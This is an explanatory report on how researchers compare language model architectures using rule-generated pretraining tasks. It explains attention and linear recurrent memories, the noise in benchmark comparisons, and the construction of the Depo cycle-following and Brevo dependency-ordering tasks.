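# Synthetic pretraining tasks for comparing language model architectures on multi-step reasoning

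## What is being compared, and what is a synthetic pretraining task?

A synthetic pretraining task is a dataset that a short program generates by fixed rules. Every example comes with its correct answer, and the researcher sets the difficulty. To compare architectures, researchers train small language models on this data starting from random weights, so any skill a model ends up with comes from this training. An architecture is the design of a neural network, meaning which layers it has and how information moves between them. It does not include the network's size or training data.

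Much of the current interest comes from the work of one researcher, Allen-Zhu. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained models of several designs on five such tasks and ranked the designs by what they learned. Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2026) then checked the rankings against models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens or more of web text. To follow either paper, a reader needs to know how a language model works internally and how the designs differ.

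### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token at every position in every training text.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan that nearly all these models share. Each token becomes a vector of *d* numbers, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a final step turns the last layer's vectors into scores over the vocabulary. In each layer, a sequence mixer moves information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. The designs compared here differ mainly in the sequence mixer.

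Each part computes a correction and adds it to the vector it works on, rather than overwriting that vector. If X is the set of vectors entering a layer, then (leaving out some rescaling) Y = X + Mixer(X), and the layer's output is Y + MLP(Y). Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. A fact that layer 1 writes at some position can therefore still be there for layer 7 to use.

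In a Transformer, the design behind most large language models, the sequence mixer is attention. Attention computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector at each position. The output at position *t* is a weighted average of the values at positions up to *t*, where the weight on position *i* is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ). If the query's dot product with one key is much larger than with the others, the output is close to that position's value. This attention is called causal because it uses only positions up to *t*. Without that restriction, the model could copy the next token from the input during training instead of learning to predict it.

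Shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the output of a single attention layer, because a weighted average ignores order. Most Transformers therefore add a position encoding. The usual one, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so how well they match depends on the distance between them. A NoPE model has no position encoding. It gets some information about order only from the causal limit, because early positions draw on fewer tokens. Allen-Zhu notes in Part 4.1 that RoPE models often do badly on texts longer than those in training, while NoPE models handle longer texts better but perform worse overall.

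### A growing cache or a fixed-size state

Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A Transformer that is generating text also has to store the key and value of every token so far. Linear recurrent models replace that growing store with a fixed-size matrix.

The step from one to the other is short, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, set it out. Drop the exponential and the averaging from attention, and the output becomes the sum of vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ) over all earlier positions. The query now factors out, leaving the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ, a single matrix S that the model can update one token at a time:

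Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜqₜ.

Suppose the keys in this memory have two dimensions, with (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Multiplying S by A's key returns A's value exactly. No third key can be perpendicular to both, so the key for a third item, C, must overlap with at least one of them. If C's key is (0.6, 0.8), looking up A returns A's value plus 0.6 times C's value. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) calls such interference "memory collisions", which become inevitable once there are more key-value pairs than key dimensions.

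Gated linear attention (GLA) eases the crowding by letting old material fade:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

The update shrinks the old memory, then adds the new key-value pair. The model computes αₜ from the current token as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each coordinate of the key, so some coordinates can persist while others clear. The original design deliberately slows the fading by taking the sixteenth root of the raw gate. A raw gate of 0.5 becomes about 0.96, so the memory takes sixteen tokens to halve.

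Mamba2 uses a single number αₜ where GLA has a list, so that Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and the whole matrix fades at one rate. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) also has a single fading rate, but it first looks up what the memory returns for the new key and then writes only the correction:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ,

where βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it writes. The difference matters when a key turns up twice with different values. Under the additive rules a lookup returns a blend of the old value and the new one. Under GDN's rule, with βₜ close to 1 and a key of unit length, it returns nearly the new value alone.

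Allen-Zhu gave every linear model in Part 4.2 a memory of 256*d* numbers per layer. A Transformer with full-width keys and values stores 2*d* numbers per token per layer. The linear models' memory is therefore as large as the Transformer's memory for 128 tokens, and it stays that size however long the text gets.

### Associative recall, and why attention needs two layers for it

The standard small test of such memories is associative recall. Arora and colleagues give an example with five pairs:

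A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

The model then gets the letters A, C, F, E and B and has to output 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The program makes up new pairs for each example, so memorising pairs during training doesn't help, and the model has to get the answers from the context.

A single attention layer can't solve this task just by having the second A attend to the first. Under causal attention, the first A's position has access only to A and whatever came before it. The 4 comes after, so it can't be retrieved from that position.

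The usual solution takes two layers. In layer 1, every position attends to the one before it and adds that token's identity to its own residual stream, so the position holding 4 also records that A came just before it. In layer 2, the second A's query matches that record and retrieves the 4 stored there. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes its rule as predicting B if the current symbol is A and a B came after the previous A.

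*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. The proof uses communication complexity, the theory of how much information two parties must exchange to compute a joint answer. It does not rule out very large single-layer models, and Allen-Zhu describes in Part 4.1 how a wide single layer can solve the task by gathering most of the context into one position and using the MLP to search it. In a small experiment with sequences of 500 tokens, one layer needed a width of 128, while two layers needed a width of 16. One layer of width 16 was also enough once it had Canon layers, small additions that mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. Canon layers do the copying that would otherwise take up an attention layer.

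Linear recurrent models have the same problem in another form. Each update stores a key and a value computed from the same position, so to store 4 with A as its key, the position of 4 must already contain some information about A. Current versions of GLA, Mamba2 and GDN include a short convolution (a weighted sum over a few neighbouring tokens), which can provide that information.

### Hops, written steps and what training finds

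One lookup of this kind is called a hop. A k-hop question needs k lookups, and each one after the first uses the previous result. Allen-Zhu gives an everyday example in Part 4.2. Given "Ann was born in 1987", finding Ann's birth year takes one hop. If we are also told that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, finding Bob's birth year takes two hops, from Bob to Ann and then from Ann to 1987.

A model can make the two hops in two ways. In latent reasoning, it does both inside its layers and outputs the year directly. In a chain of thought, it writes the intermediate step, "Ann", before the answer, so each remaining lookup is a one-hop question. The multi-step reasoning tasks in Part 4.1 allow no written steps, because writing them would turn a k-hop question into a series of simple recalls. Allen-Zhu multiplies the internal steps by the written ones. A model that takes four internal steps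 for each of eight written steps completes 32 in total, and only the four internal steps reflect the architecture. Reasoning depth is the number of sequential hops a model can answer correctly without writing anything down. Reasoning breadth is the size of the dependency graph (a set of items that depend on other items) that it can resolve before it begins to answer.

The two-layer recipe for recall shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Expressivity is what some setting of the weights could compute, and learnability is what training arrives at within a given budget. Synthetic pretraining comparisons mostly measure learnability. In Part 4.1, every architecture trains on identical data for the same number of steps, and Allen-Zhu reports the best accuracy across several learning rates. A failure counts as evidence of slow learning, since a longer run might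 have succeeded. Expressivity still matters when a fixed-size state is too small for its input, because the model then cannot reproduce that input exactly, however long it trains. Without such a limit, Part 4.2's slogan, "existence is cheap; learnability is everything," is a fair guide to what separates one design from another.

### What generated data is for

In industry, "synthetic data" often means text that a language model has written or reworded. Nemotron-CC, the web corpus in Part 4.2, includes a good deal of reworded text. Synthetic pretraining tasks instead use data generated by rules, without a language model. Rule-generated puzzles have three different uses, and this report covers only one of them.

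Some researchers use puzzles to test a finished model. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu scattered statements of five invented people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text, then asked models already trained on web text for the first person's birth year. A test like this takes little compute and resembles practical use, but a poor score is hard to interpret because it may be due to the architecture or to training text that had too few problems of that kind.

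Training a small model from scratch only on puzzles rules out the second explanation, and comparisons of architectures rely on this. The data is unlimited and free of errors, and it covers every difficulty level of the skill, so a model can learn two hops before it has to manage three. If one design still falls behind another of the same size after the same number of training steps, missing data is not the reason. However, these models have not been trained on any English, and whether their ranking carries over to models that have is a separate question.

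Developers can also add generated puzzles to a production model's training data to improve it. Allen-Zhu recommends mixing in retrieval and multi-hop examples from an early stage of pretraining. This may be good advice, but the runs in Part 4.2 did not test it, because all 64 models trained on the same web corpus with no such examples added.

### From copying to multi-step tasks

Researchers have long compared model designs by training them on toy problems. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM, a recurrent network that was for years the standard model for sequences. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) used early forms of today's copying and recall tasks to compare a plain LSTM with two versions of a neural network that could write to and read from a separate memory.

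In the copying task, each network trained on random sequences of up to 20 items and was then tested on longer ones. The LSTM failed beyond 20 items, while the networks with a memory made only a few mistakes at length 120. In the recall task, each network saw a list of two to six items, then saw one of them again and had to produce the item that had followed it. The networks with a memory brought the error close to zero within about 30,000 examples, and the LSTM had not done so after a million. The 2025 comparisons still train different designs on the same puzzle in the same way and measure which learns faster.

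By 2023 the usual synthetic recall task had become too easy to be informative. Models built on gated convolutions, a substitute for attention that needs less compute, solved it perfectly. Yet when Arora and colleagues pretrained 17 language models on real text, the gated-convolution models did worse than attention models, and on average 82% of the gap came from tokens that the model could have predicted by recalling something earlier in the passage. They attributed the mismatch to the synthetic task, which had one query per example, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. A version with many queries at varying positions and 8,192 symbols reproduced the gap. A synthetic task that is easier than the skill it stands for can therefore hide an architecture's weakness at that skill.

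Allen-Zhu went further in Part 4.1 and left out copying and recall as too shallow, since small models with few layers can solve them. Two of the five replacement tasks require many dependent steps over the context. In one, the model follows links through a shuffled permutation, and in the other, it puts the dependencies in a graph in order. The models used for these two tasks had 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768, so the largest was about the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

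The simpler tasks are still in use. In November 2026, Zuhri and colleagues gathered 16 of them, including recall, copying, counting and sorting, and trained 24 architectures on each. Their models have at most about 200,000 parameters, and one training run takes around seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

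## Why not simply compare architectures on ordinary text?

People use language models on real text, so most architecture papers compare designs by training them on the same web text. They report the loss on held-out text, the accuracy on standard benchmarks, or both. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu gives three reasons not to rely on this method. First, the loss averages over many skills. Second, benchmark scores vary more between training runs than between designs. Third, models of the size most researchers can afford, which Allen-Zhu calls academic scale (about 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens), don't learn the harder reasoning skills at all.

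### What the loss measures

The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

A rare skill hardly changes a model's average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted only by making two lookups, and that a model without this skill can narrow the answer down to three equally likely candidates. Its loss on each such token is ln 3, or about 1.10, while a model with the skill has a loss near zero. Averaged over the whole text, the difference is 0.0011. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of the same 300-million-parameter model that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Their losses had a standard deviation of 0.008, about seven times the difference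 made by the skill.

Published comparisons contain much larger mismatches between loss and ability. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One was the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers. With 2.9 billion parameters, it had the same pretraining loss as a plain Transformer with 738 million. But after fine-tuning, it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the plain Transformer scored 78.3.

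Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, found a more extreme case. They replaced the weighted average in attention with a sigmoid function, which weighs each position separately. The validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy on 12 benchmarks fell by 16 points. The loss ranked the two designs correctly but didn't reflect how much worse the new one was. A different modification raised the loss by 13% and lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch mainly in changes to attention's output, and they caution against drawing general conclusions about loss from it. Part 4.2 gives an example in which the rankings themselves differed. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia articles than the plain Transformer, yet was worse at retrieving a stated birth year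 from a short passage.

There is still a good case for comparing architectures by loss. Pretraining minimises it directly, and an architecture that predicts unseen text better has, in that sense, learned more from its training text. Loss weights each skill by how often it helps predict real text, whereas someone designing a puzzle has to choose which skills count. It also varies little between runs because it averages over many tokens. Even in Allen-Zhu's repeated runs, perplexity was among the more stable measures.

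Researchers can also reduce the averaging problem by computing the loss only on the tokens of interest, as Arora and colleagues did for tokens that needed recall. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, applied a similar idea to benchmarks. They measured how much probability a model gave to the text of the right answer, in bits per byte, instead of counting right answers. They then used models with 150 million parameters, trained on 25 different text collections, to predict which collection in each pair would give the better model at 1 billion parameters. On an average of 30 benchmarks, the usual scores predicted the winner 77.0% of the time and bits per byte 83.7%. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the figure rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. These models differed in their training data and not in their architecture, so the evidence for architecture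 comparisons is indirect, but it suggests that some of the trouble with benchmarks comes from how researchers score them.

Loss is the right measure of which architecture predicts text better. Loss on selected tokens is a reasonable measure of a particular skill, but only if the models have begun to learn that skill.

### How much scores vary between identical designs

For the academic-scale runs in Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu trained Transformers, GLA, Mamba2 and GDN on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and SlimPajama, two public text collections. All the designs got the same data in the same order. To measure how much results vary by chance, Allen-Zhu also trained the RoPE Transformer with eight random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data.

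Their scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On most other tests of this kind the variation was 1 to 3 points. It was larger on tests where the model writes out a fact from a supplied document: 9 points on FDA, 8 on SWDE and 3 to 5 on the others. After a reviewer asked about the data order, Allen-Zhu held it fixed and changed only the starting weights, and the scores still varied a great deal. HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation, was one of the few stable benchmarks.

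Designs at this scale typically differ by 1 to 2 points, according to the conference version of Allen-Zhu's paper. If the gap between the best and worst of eight runs is 4 points, the standard deviation is roughly 1.4 points for a single run and about 2 points for the difference between two runs. Two runs of the same design would then differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A 2-point gain on LAMBADA is therefore very weak evidence that one design is better than another when each was trained only once.

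Some differences were still large enough to stand out:

- The linear models did worse than the Transformers on FDA and SWDE, even though the documents were shorter than the texts used in training. Adding Canon layers did not close the gap. Allen-Zhu tried three learning rates for the linear models and two for the Transformers and counted the best score on each task, so the procedure, if anything, favoured the linear models.
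- The NoPE Transformer and GLA were clearly weak in their basic forms. Canon layers raised the first to the level of the RoPE Transformer and the second to the level of Mamba2 and GDN.
- Mamba2 without its short convolution dropped to the level of GLA.
- Among Transformers with Canon layers, those with little or no rotary position encoding handled long inputs better.

Smaller differences between architectures disappeared. The RoPE Transformer scored about the same with and without Canon layers, and most of the linear models scored close to one another once they had Canon layers. Allen-Zhu repeated the runs for only one design, so applying its margin of noise to the others is an assumption.

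Independent work confirms that single benchmarks are noisy and shows that averages over many benchmarks are much less so. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter Transformer three times and got a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on their 12-benchmark average. They used this average to compare 19 modified designs with the original. Six were better by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by more than two, and seven were within the noise. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, two of the improvements remained. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds they tried.

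So even at academic scale, a researcher with repeated runs and a broad average can pick out the bad designs and perhaps one or two good ones. Ranking the good ones is harder. When Zhao and colleagues retrained seven of the promising designs at 3 billion parameters, all seven still beat the baseline, but their order bore little relation to their order at 1.2 billion (the rank correlation was −0.27).

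Researchers had run into both problems before. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Narang and colleagues, tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase, at around 220 million parameters, and found that most gave no improvement. A year later, Tay and colleagues reported that the best architecture changes with scale. Going from the "base" to the "large" size lowered the loss of Performer, a design with linear-time attention, by 2.7%, and that of the plain Transformer by 8.4%. Some of their other examples are weaker. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, led the plain Transformer by 0.3 points on one benchmark at the smallest size and fell behind at larger sizes, but a lead that small may have been noise. Rankings that change with scale are also a problem for synthetic tasks, because the models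 trained on them are even smaller.

### The two-hop birth-year test

More runs and better averages can reduce noise, but they can't help if no architecture has learned the skill being tested. Allen-Zhu found the existing tests of multi-step reasoning unsuitable at academic scale. Finding one odd sentence hidden in a long text was too easy, while BABILong, which hides small stories in filler text, was too hard. In one BABILong task, a character picks up a bottle and walks to the balcony, and the model has to say where the bottle is. Even without the filler, models scored below 37% on it, which Allen-Zhu attributes to guessing.

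Allen-Zhu therefore wrote what may be the simplest two-hop test in plain English. The prompt opens with a note that some birth years are given directly and others only by comparison. Three sentences then give the birth years of three invented people, each a different year between 1950 and 2009. Three more sentences each link a new person to one of the first three, in the form "[name] was born in the same year as [name]". The pairing is random and one to one, and the links always come after the stated years. The last sentence is about one of the new people and stops after "was born in the year of", so the model only has to supply the year. A longer version scatters the six sentences through a Wikipedia article.

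A model that only notices which three years appear in the prompt can guess among them and be right 33.3% of the time. The academic-scale models scored between 30% and 36%, even without any Wikipedia text. If the test had 1,000 questions, as it did in Part 4.2, guessing would give scores with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a group of guessing models would produce about the same range. The one-hop version did separate the designs, with Transformers ahead of linear models at 500 tokens of background text or fewer. Scale does not quickly solve the problem. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, only the Transformers rose noticeably above chance, to about 50%.

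Allen-Zhu blames failures like this mainly on the training data. Web text has few hard examples and even fewer of medium difficulty. A model that sees one-hop and three-hop problems but no two-hop ones may learn to solve the three-hop problems only after very long training, at a point that depends on chance.

An independent experiment supports this explanation. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained on ordinary text. Their prompts linked invented names in chains of two sentences. For example, one sentence placed species A in genus B, another placed genus B in family C, and the model had to name the family of A. The model did well when the prompt had one chain, but that prompt contained only one family, so the model could answer without following any links. When they added a second, unrelated chain,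 the probability of the right answer fell by half, and the model gave the wrong family about the same probability. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts with two chains each, after which it answered correctly with high probability, even with five chains in the prompt.

The architecture could evidently do the task, and a small amount of the right data was enough to bring out the skill. A low score after pretraining on web text therefore reflects the text more than the architecture. The model still appeared to be guessing when the experiment used probabilities as well as right and wrong answers, so better scoring of the kind Heineman and colleagues recommend may not help much with a skill this undeveloped.

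One could instead pretrain each design on web text, fine-tune it briefly on two-hop problems and compare the results. Allen-Zhu objects to comparing designs after reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, because nobody can tell whether a gain comes from the architecture, the pretraining or the reinforcement learning. The objection is weaker if every design gets the same short fine-tuning run, but each would still need its own expensive pretraining run.

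### What each kind of run costs

In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu reports that one synthetic run takes about 10 to 128 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The upper figure is for a 12-layer model of width 768, trained on eight GPUs for up to 16 hours. Training on a trillion tokens of real text takes about 7,000 GPU-hours for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 40,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model, even on the faster H200. The 8-billion-parameter run costs roughly $100,000. Allen-Zhu summarises the difference as a factor of 100 to 1,000 per run.

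That factor applies to the trillion-token runs, but most university studies train on a tenth as many tokens. At Allen-Zhu's rate of 5,200 H200 GPU-hours per billion parameters per trillion tokens, an academic-scale run takes about 680 GPU-hours, only around five times as much as the largest synthetic run. Synthetic comparisons also need more than one run per design. Each score on the two multi-step reasoning tasks in Part 4.1 is the best of four runs with different learning rates, so a single score can take about 500 H100 GPU-hours.

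Repeated runs widen the gap further. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, detecting a 1-point difference on LAMBADA at two standard errors takes about 16 runs, or nearly 11,000 H200 GPU-hours, per design. On the two-hop test, all the academic-scale models scored at chance, so no number of runs would produce a ranking.

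## How are the permutation and dependency tasks built?

A synthetic task can rank architectures only if a small model can learn it within hours and better and worse architectures get clearly different scores. Allen-Zhu chose the five tasks in Part 4.1 by four criteria.

### The design criteria

A task must not be shallow, which rules out copying and associative recall. When a task has many dependent steps, each layer can build on the results of earlier layers.

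The model must also reason without writing out its steps. Whether this restriction is still right for models that can write them out is a separate dispute.

Test problems must not be longer than training problems. Allen-Zhu considers length generalisation, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training, too unstable for comparing designs because it varies with the random seed and the order of the data. Some methods that improve it also make models worse at ordinary lengths. A practical reason for the limit is that people usually summarise a long document into a shorter passage before the hard reasoning starts. However, the main attraction of linear recurrent models is that they handle long texts efficiently, and the five tasks don't test this fully. Their context windows are at most 2,048 tokens, so they can expose a weakness at short range but not measure how a design performs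 at 100,000 tokens.

Finally, the task has to test a skill that a language model can't simply leave to a tool. Adding ten-digit numbers doesn't qualify, because a model can hand the sum to a Python interpreter. Llama 3 70B gets 452,352 + 547,647 wrong, and Allen-Zhu blames failures like this on a shortage of such sums in the training data, not on the architecture. Following links through a list still counts, even though a Python program can do it, because someone first has to turn the text into a list of links, and in ordinary reading that takes most of the effort.

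### Depo: following links around a cycle

Depo measures reasoning depth. A program builds each problem as follows:

1. It picks a number of nodes, n, between 3 and a maximum N.
2. It arranges the n nodes in a random cycle, so that each node leads to exactly one other and the last leads back to the first.
3. It writes the n links as pairs of nodes, in shuffled order.
4. It adds ten queries, or n queries if n is below ten. Each has a random start node and a hop count k, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to K. The answer follows each query.

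With six nodes, the cycle might be 4→1→6→3→2→5→4. After shuffling, its links could reach the model as

3 2 5 4 1 6 2 5 4 1 6 3

In the format from Allen-Zhu's conference version, a marker for the hop count comes next, then the start node, then the answer. If the marker stands for three hops and the start node is 6, the last pair, 6 3, leads to 3. The first pair, 3 2, then leads to 2, and the fourth pair, 2 5, leads to the answer, 5. The order of the pairs doesn't indicate which one to use next.

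Even a single hop is slightly harder than ordinary recall. The 6 also ends the pair 1 6, where it is followed by 2, the first token of the next pair. An induction head that copied the token after each earlier 6 would retrieve both 3 and 2. The model therefore has to learn which tokens begin a pair and which end one.

The single cycle also makes it harder for a model to skip lookups. A random permutation usually splits into several loops, some very short. If 6 led to 3 and 3 led back to 6, eight hops from 6 would end at 6, and a model could get the right answer without doing eight lookups. In a single cycle of n nodes, a walk returns to its start only after n hops, so this shortcut is possible only in the smallest training problems.

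Depo has two variants. In Depo1, a node's name is one or two tokens from a vocabulary of 50, N is 225, 300 or 375, and K is 8. In Depo2, a name is five to seven tokens long, N is 75, 100 or 125, and K is 16. The Depo2 vocabulary has four symbols, plus four more that appear only at the end of a name and mark where it ends, as 7 does in 3 1 4 4 7. No single token identifies a node, and one link takes 10 to 14 tokens, so the model has to assemble each name before it can look anything up. Allen-Zhu compares the end symbols to the word boundaries in ordinary tokenised text. Both variants also have an easier version with K = 4 for designs that learn little at these settings.

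The program generates new problems throughout training, and there are too many possible ones to memorise. Twenty nodes alone can form about 10¹⁷ different cycles. Allen-Zhu computes the loss only on the answers and the markers next to them. The links are random, so a model could learn very little from predicting them. Leaving them out of the loss halved the training time without changing how the architectures compared.

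All test problems have the maximum number of nodes, n = N, and Allen-Zhu reports accuracy at k = K and k = K/2. These are the hardest problems that still fall within the training range. Guessing is much less of a problem than on the birth-year test, because a model that picks one of 375 nodes at random is right 0.3% of the time.

A model's accuracy on Depo2 can be higher than the share of nodes it found. Allen-Zhu describes Depo's accuracy as token-level and counts it over all answer tokens in the window. If the model sees the correct earlier tokens of a node's name when it predicts the next one, as in training, it can often complete the name by finding the one in the context that begins the same way. In that case, it is mainly the first tokens of each name that test whether the model can follow the k hops.

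### How often large problems appear in training

Training uses a fixed mixture of easy and hard problems instead of a curriculum. Hop counts are sampled uniformly from the start, but small cycles are more common than large ones so that a model can learn the basic lookup on short lists. Allen-Zhu chose not to raise the difficulty on a schedule because the schedule could add noise to the comparisons.

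Part 4.1 is inconsistent about how strongly the mixture favours small problems. The description of Depo first has n drawn uniformly, then with probability proportional to 1/√(N+n). The description of Brevo refers to "the same sampling distribution" and prints it as 1/(√N+n). These look alike but behave very differently. For N = 375:

| | 1/√(N+n) | 1/(√N+n) |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier n = 3 is than n = 375 | 1.4 times | 18 times |
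| Average number of nodes | about 178 | about 110 |
| Share of problems with more than half the maximum | 46% | 22% |
| Share of problems with 37 nodes or fewer | 11% | 33% |

The first formula is almost uniform and would give an average of 189 nodes. Allen-Zhu writes that the distribution "biases training toward simpler cases", which fits the second formula much better. That suggests a misplaced root sign in the section on Depo, but the text doesn't settle it. The program that generated the data would show which formula was used, but Allen-Zhu said it would take additional time to release. Part 4.2 describes code in a GitHub repository called PhysicsLM4 as public, but that code is for the 64 models trained on real text.

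The ambiguity does no obvious harm within Part 4.1, because every architecture trained on the same problems in the same order. It matters more for anyone repeating the experiments. Nearly every problem has ten queries regardless of its size, so the second formula gives large problems about half as much weight in the loss as the first does. Allen-Zhu says the supply of easy and medium problems largely determines whether a model learns the hard ones. Using the wrong formula in a replication could therefore give a different reasoning depth for the same architecture, and might even change how the architectures rank.

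### Smaller versions from other researchers

Other researchers have rebuilt Depo from the published description at a much smaller size, and their versions show which details are easy to get wrong. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses cycles of 16 nodes and up to 15 hops. Because a model can also walk backwards around a cycle that short, no question needs more than eight steps. Fifteen hops forward end at the same node as one hop back, so the 15-hop questions could be among the easiest.

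Sesodia and colleagues noticed this and limited their analysis of the models' internal states to eight hops. They also found that one of their models went forward even where the backward route was shorter. Then they repeated the main comparison with 32 nodes, where 15 hops forward is shorter than 17 back. Allen-Zhu's test problems don't have this weakness, because even the tightest case, 16 hops on a 75-node cycle, would take 59 hops backward.

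When a problem has several queries on the same list, a model can also score points by copying earlier answers. During training, Sesodia and colleagues scored only the last of five queries. All five had the same hop count and sometimes the same start node, so a model could score about 36% by copying. For the finished models, they scored the first query instead, where always giving the same node is correct one time in 16. Copying helps much less in Depo because its cycles are long. If the ten start nodes in a test problem are independent and all have the same k, about 2% of queries repeat an earlier one at N = 225, and about 6% at N = 75.

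*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses an even smaller version that avoids both shortcuts. Its cycles have ten nodes and its queries at most four hops, so reaching the answer backwards takes at least six hops. Each node is the start of exactly one query, so there are no repeats to copy. A separator token before each link marks where the pair begins, which makes a single hop somewhat easier than in Depo. A whole problem fits into 71 tokens. The task can therefore be made much smaller, provided that the cycle has more than twice as many nodes as the deepest query has hops.

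### Brevo: putting dependencies in order

Many questions require branching lookups rather than a single chain. For example, naming Alice's nephews requires finding all of her siblings and then the sons of each. Brevo measures this kind of breadth with a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links that never form a loop.

The program picks a size n up to N and puts the nodes in a random order. It makes the first few nodes leaves, which depend on nothing. The number of leaves is random, from one to about a quarter of the nodes. Then it goes through the remaining nodes in order and makes each one depend on one to four earlier nodes, skipping any that four others already depend on. Every link runs from an earlier node to a later one, so no loop can form. Allen-Zhu capped the links at four in each direction because otherwise the graphs would be too shallow.

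The program picks the query node from the last quarter of the order, where nodes tend to have long chains of dependencies. It does not always pick the last node, which might depend on nearly all the others. The program then gives the nodes random names and lists the links in random order. The model must output every node that the query depends on, directly or indirectly, placing each node after all the nodes it depends on.

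Take a graph with six nodes and these links:

3 6 5 2 1 5 4 6 3 5

In each pair, the second node depends on the first, so 6 depends on 3 and 4, 5 depends on 1 and 3, and 2 depends on 5. If the query is 2, the model has to list 1, 3 and 5, with 5 last, so both 1 3 5 and 3 1 5 are correct. An answer that includes 4 or 6 is wrong because 2 does not depend on either.

The search for dependencies starts at 2, moves to 5, and then reaches 1 and 3. The answer has to start with a leaf, so the model must trace at least one branch to its end before its first output token, without writing down any intermediate steps.

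The first token is even harder to predict when a problem has several valid orders, because each training problem comes with only one of them. If that order is chosen at random, a model gets the lowest loss on the first token by splitting the probability between 1 and 3. To do that, it has to find every leaf that 2 depends on, which means following every branch.

Allen-Zhu goes further and argues that the model must work out the complete order before it writes anything. The support comes from an earlier study of language models trained on iGSM, a collection of generated grade-school maths problems in which quantities depend on one another. The researchers used probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. According to Allen-Zhu's summary, the models had sorted the whole dependency graph before they produced their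 first token.

For Brevo, this is a reasonable expectation but not logically necessary, because a model could find the leaves first and postpone the rest. Once it has written 1 and 3, it only needs to find a node that 2 depends on and whose own dependencies are already in the answer. The written part of the answer then works a little like a chain of thought. It can't help with the first token, so that token is the strictest test of reasoning without written steps.

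A program marks a Brevo answer correct only if it contains exactly the right nodes in a valid order, so a single missing, repeated or misplaced node makes the whole answer wrong. This magnifies small differences in accuracy per node. If an answer has 40 nodes and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get 45% of the answers right. At 99% per node, it will get 67%. A gap of 20 points between two designs can therefore arise because one makes half as many errors per node, and doesn't necessarily mean that it has an ability the other lacks.

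Brevo also does not isolate breadth completely. Allen-Zhu broke the scores down by the depth of the dependency graph behind the query. On the largest graphs, a 12-layer RoPE Transformer of width 768 answered 65% of queries correctly at depth 1 and 42% at depth 5. An architecture that is better at following long chains should therefore score somewhat higher on Brevo too.

For Brevo, as for Depo, Allen-Zhu generates fresh problems, computes the loss only on the answer, and tests on the largest size. Another version of Brevo uses names that are several tokens long, which made no noticeable difference to how the architectures compared. The last column below is the product of training steps, batch size and window length for the largest N.

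| Task | Maximum nodes (N) | Tokens per name | Context window | Training tokens at the largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depo1 | 225, 300, 375 | 1–2 | 2,048 | 29 billion |
| Depo2 | 75, 100, 125 | 5–7 | 2,048 | 39 billion |
| Brevo1 | 70, 90, 110 | 1 | 1,024 | 39 billion |
| Brevo2 | 30, 40, 50 | 2–4 | 1,536 | 74 billion |

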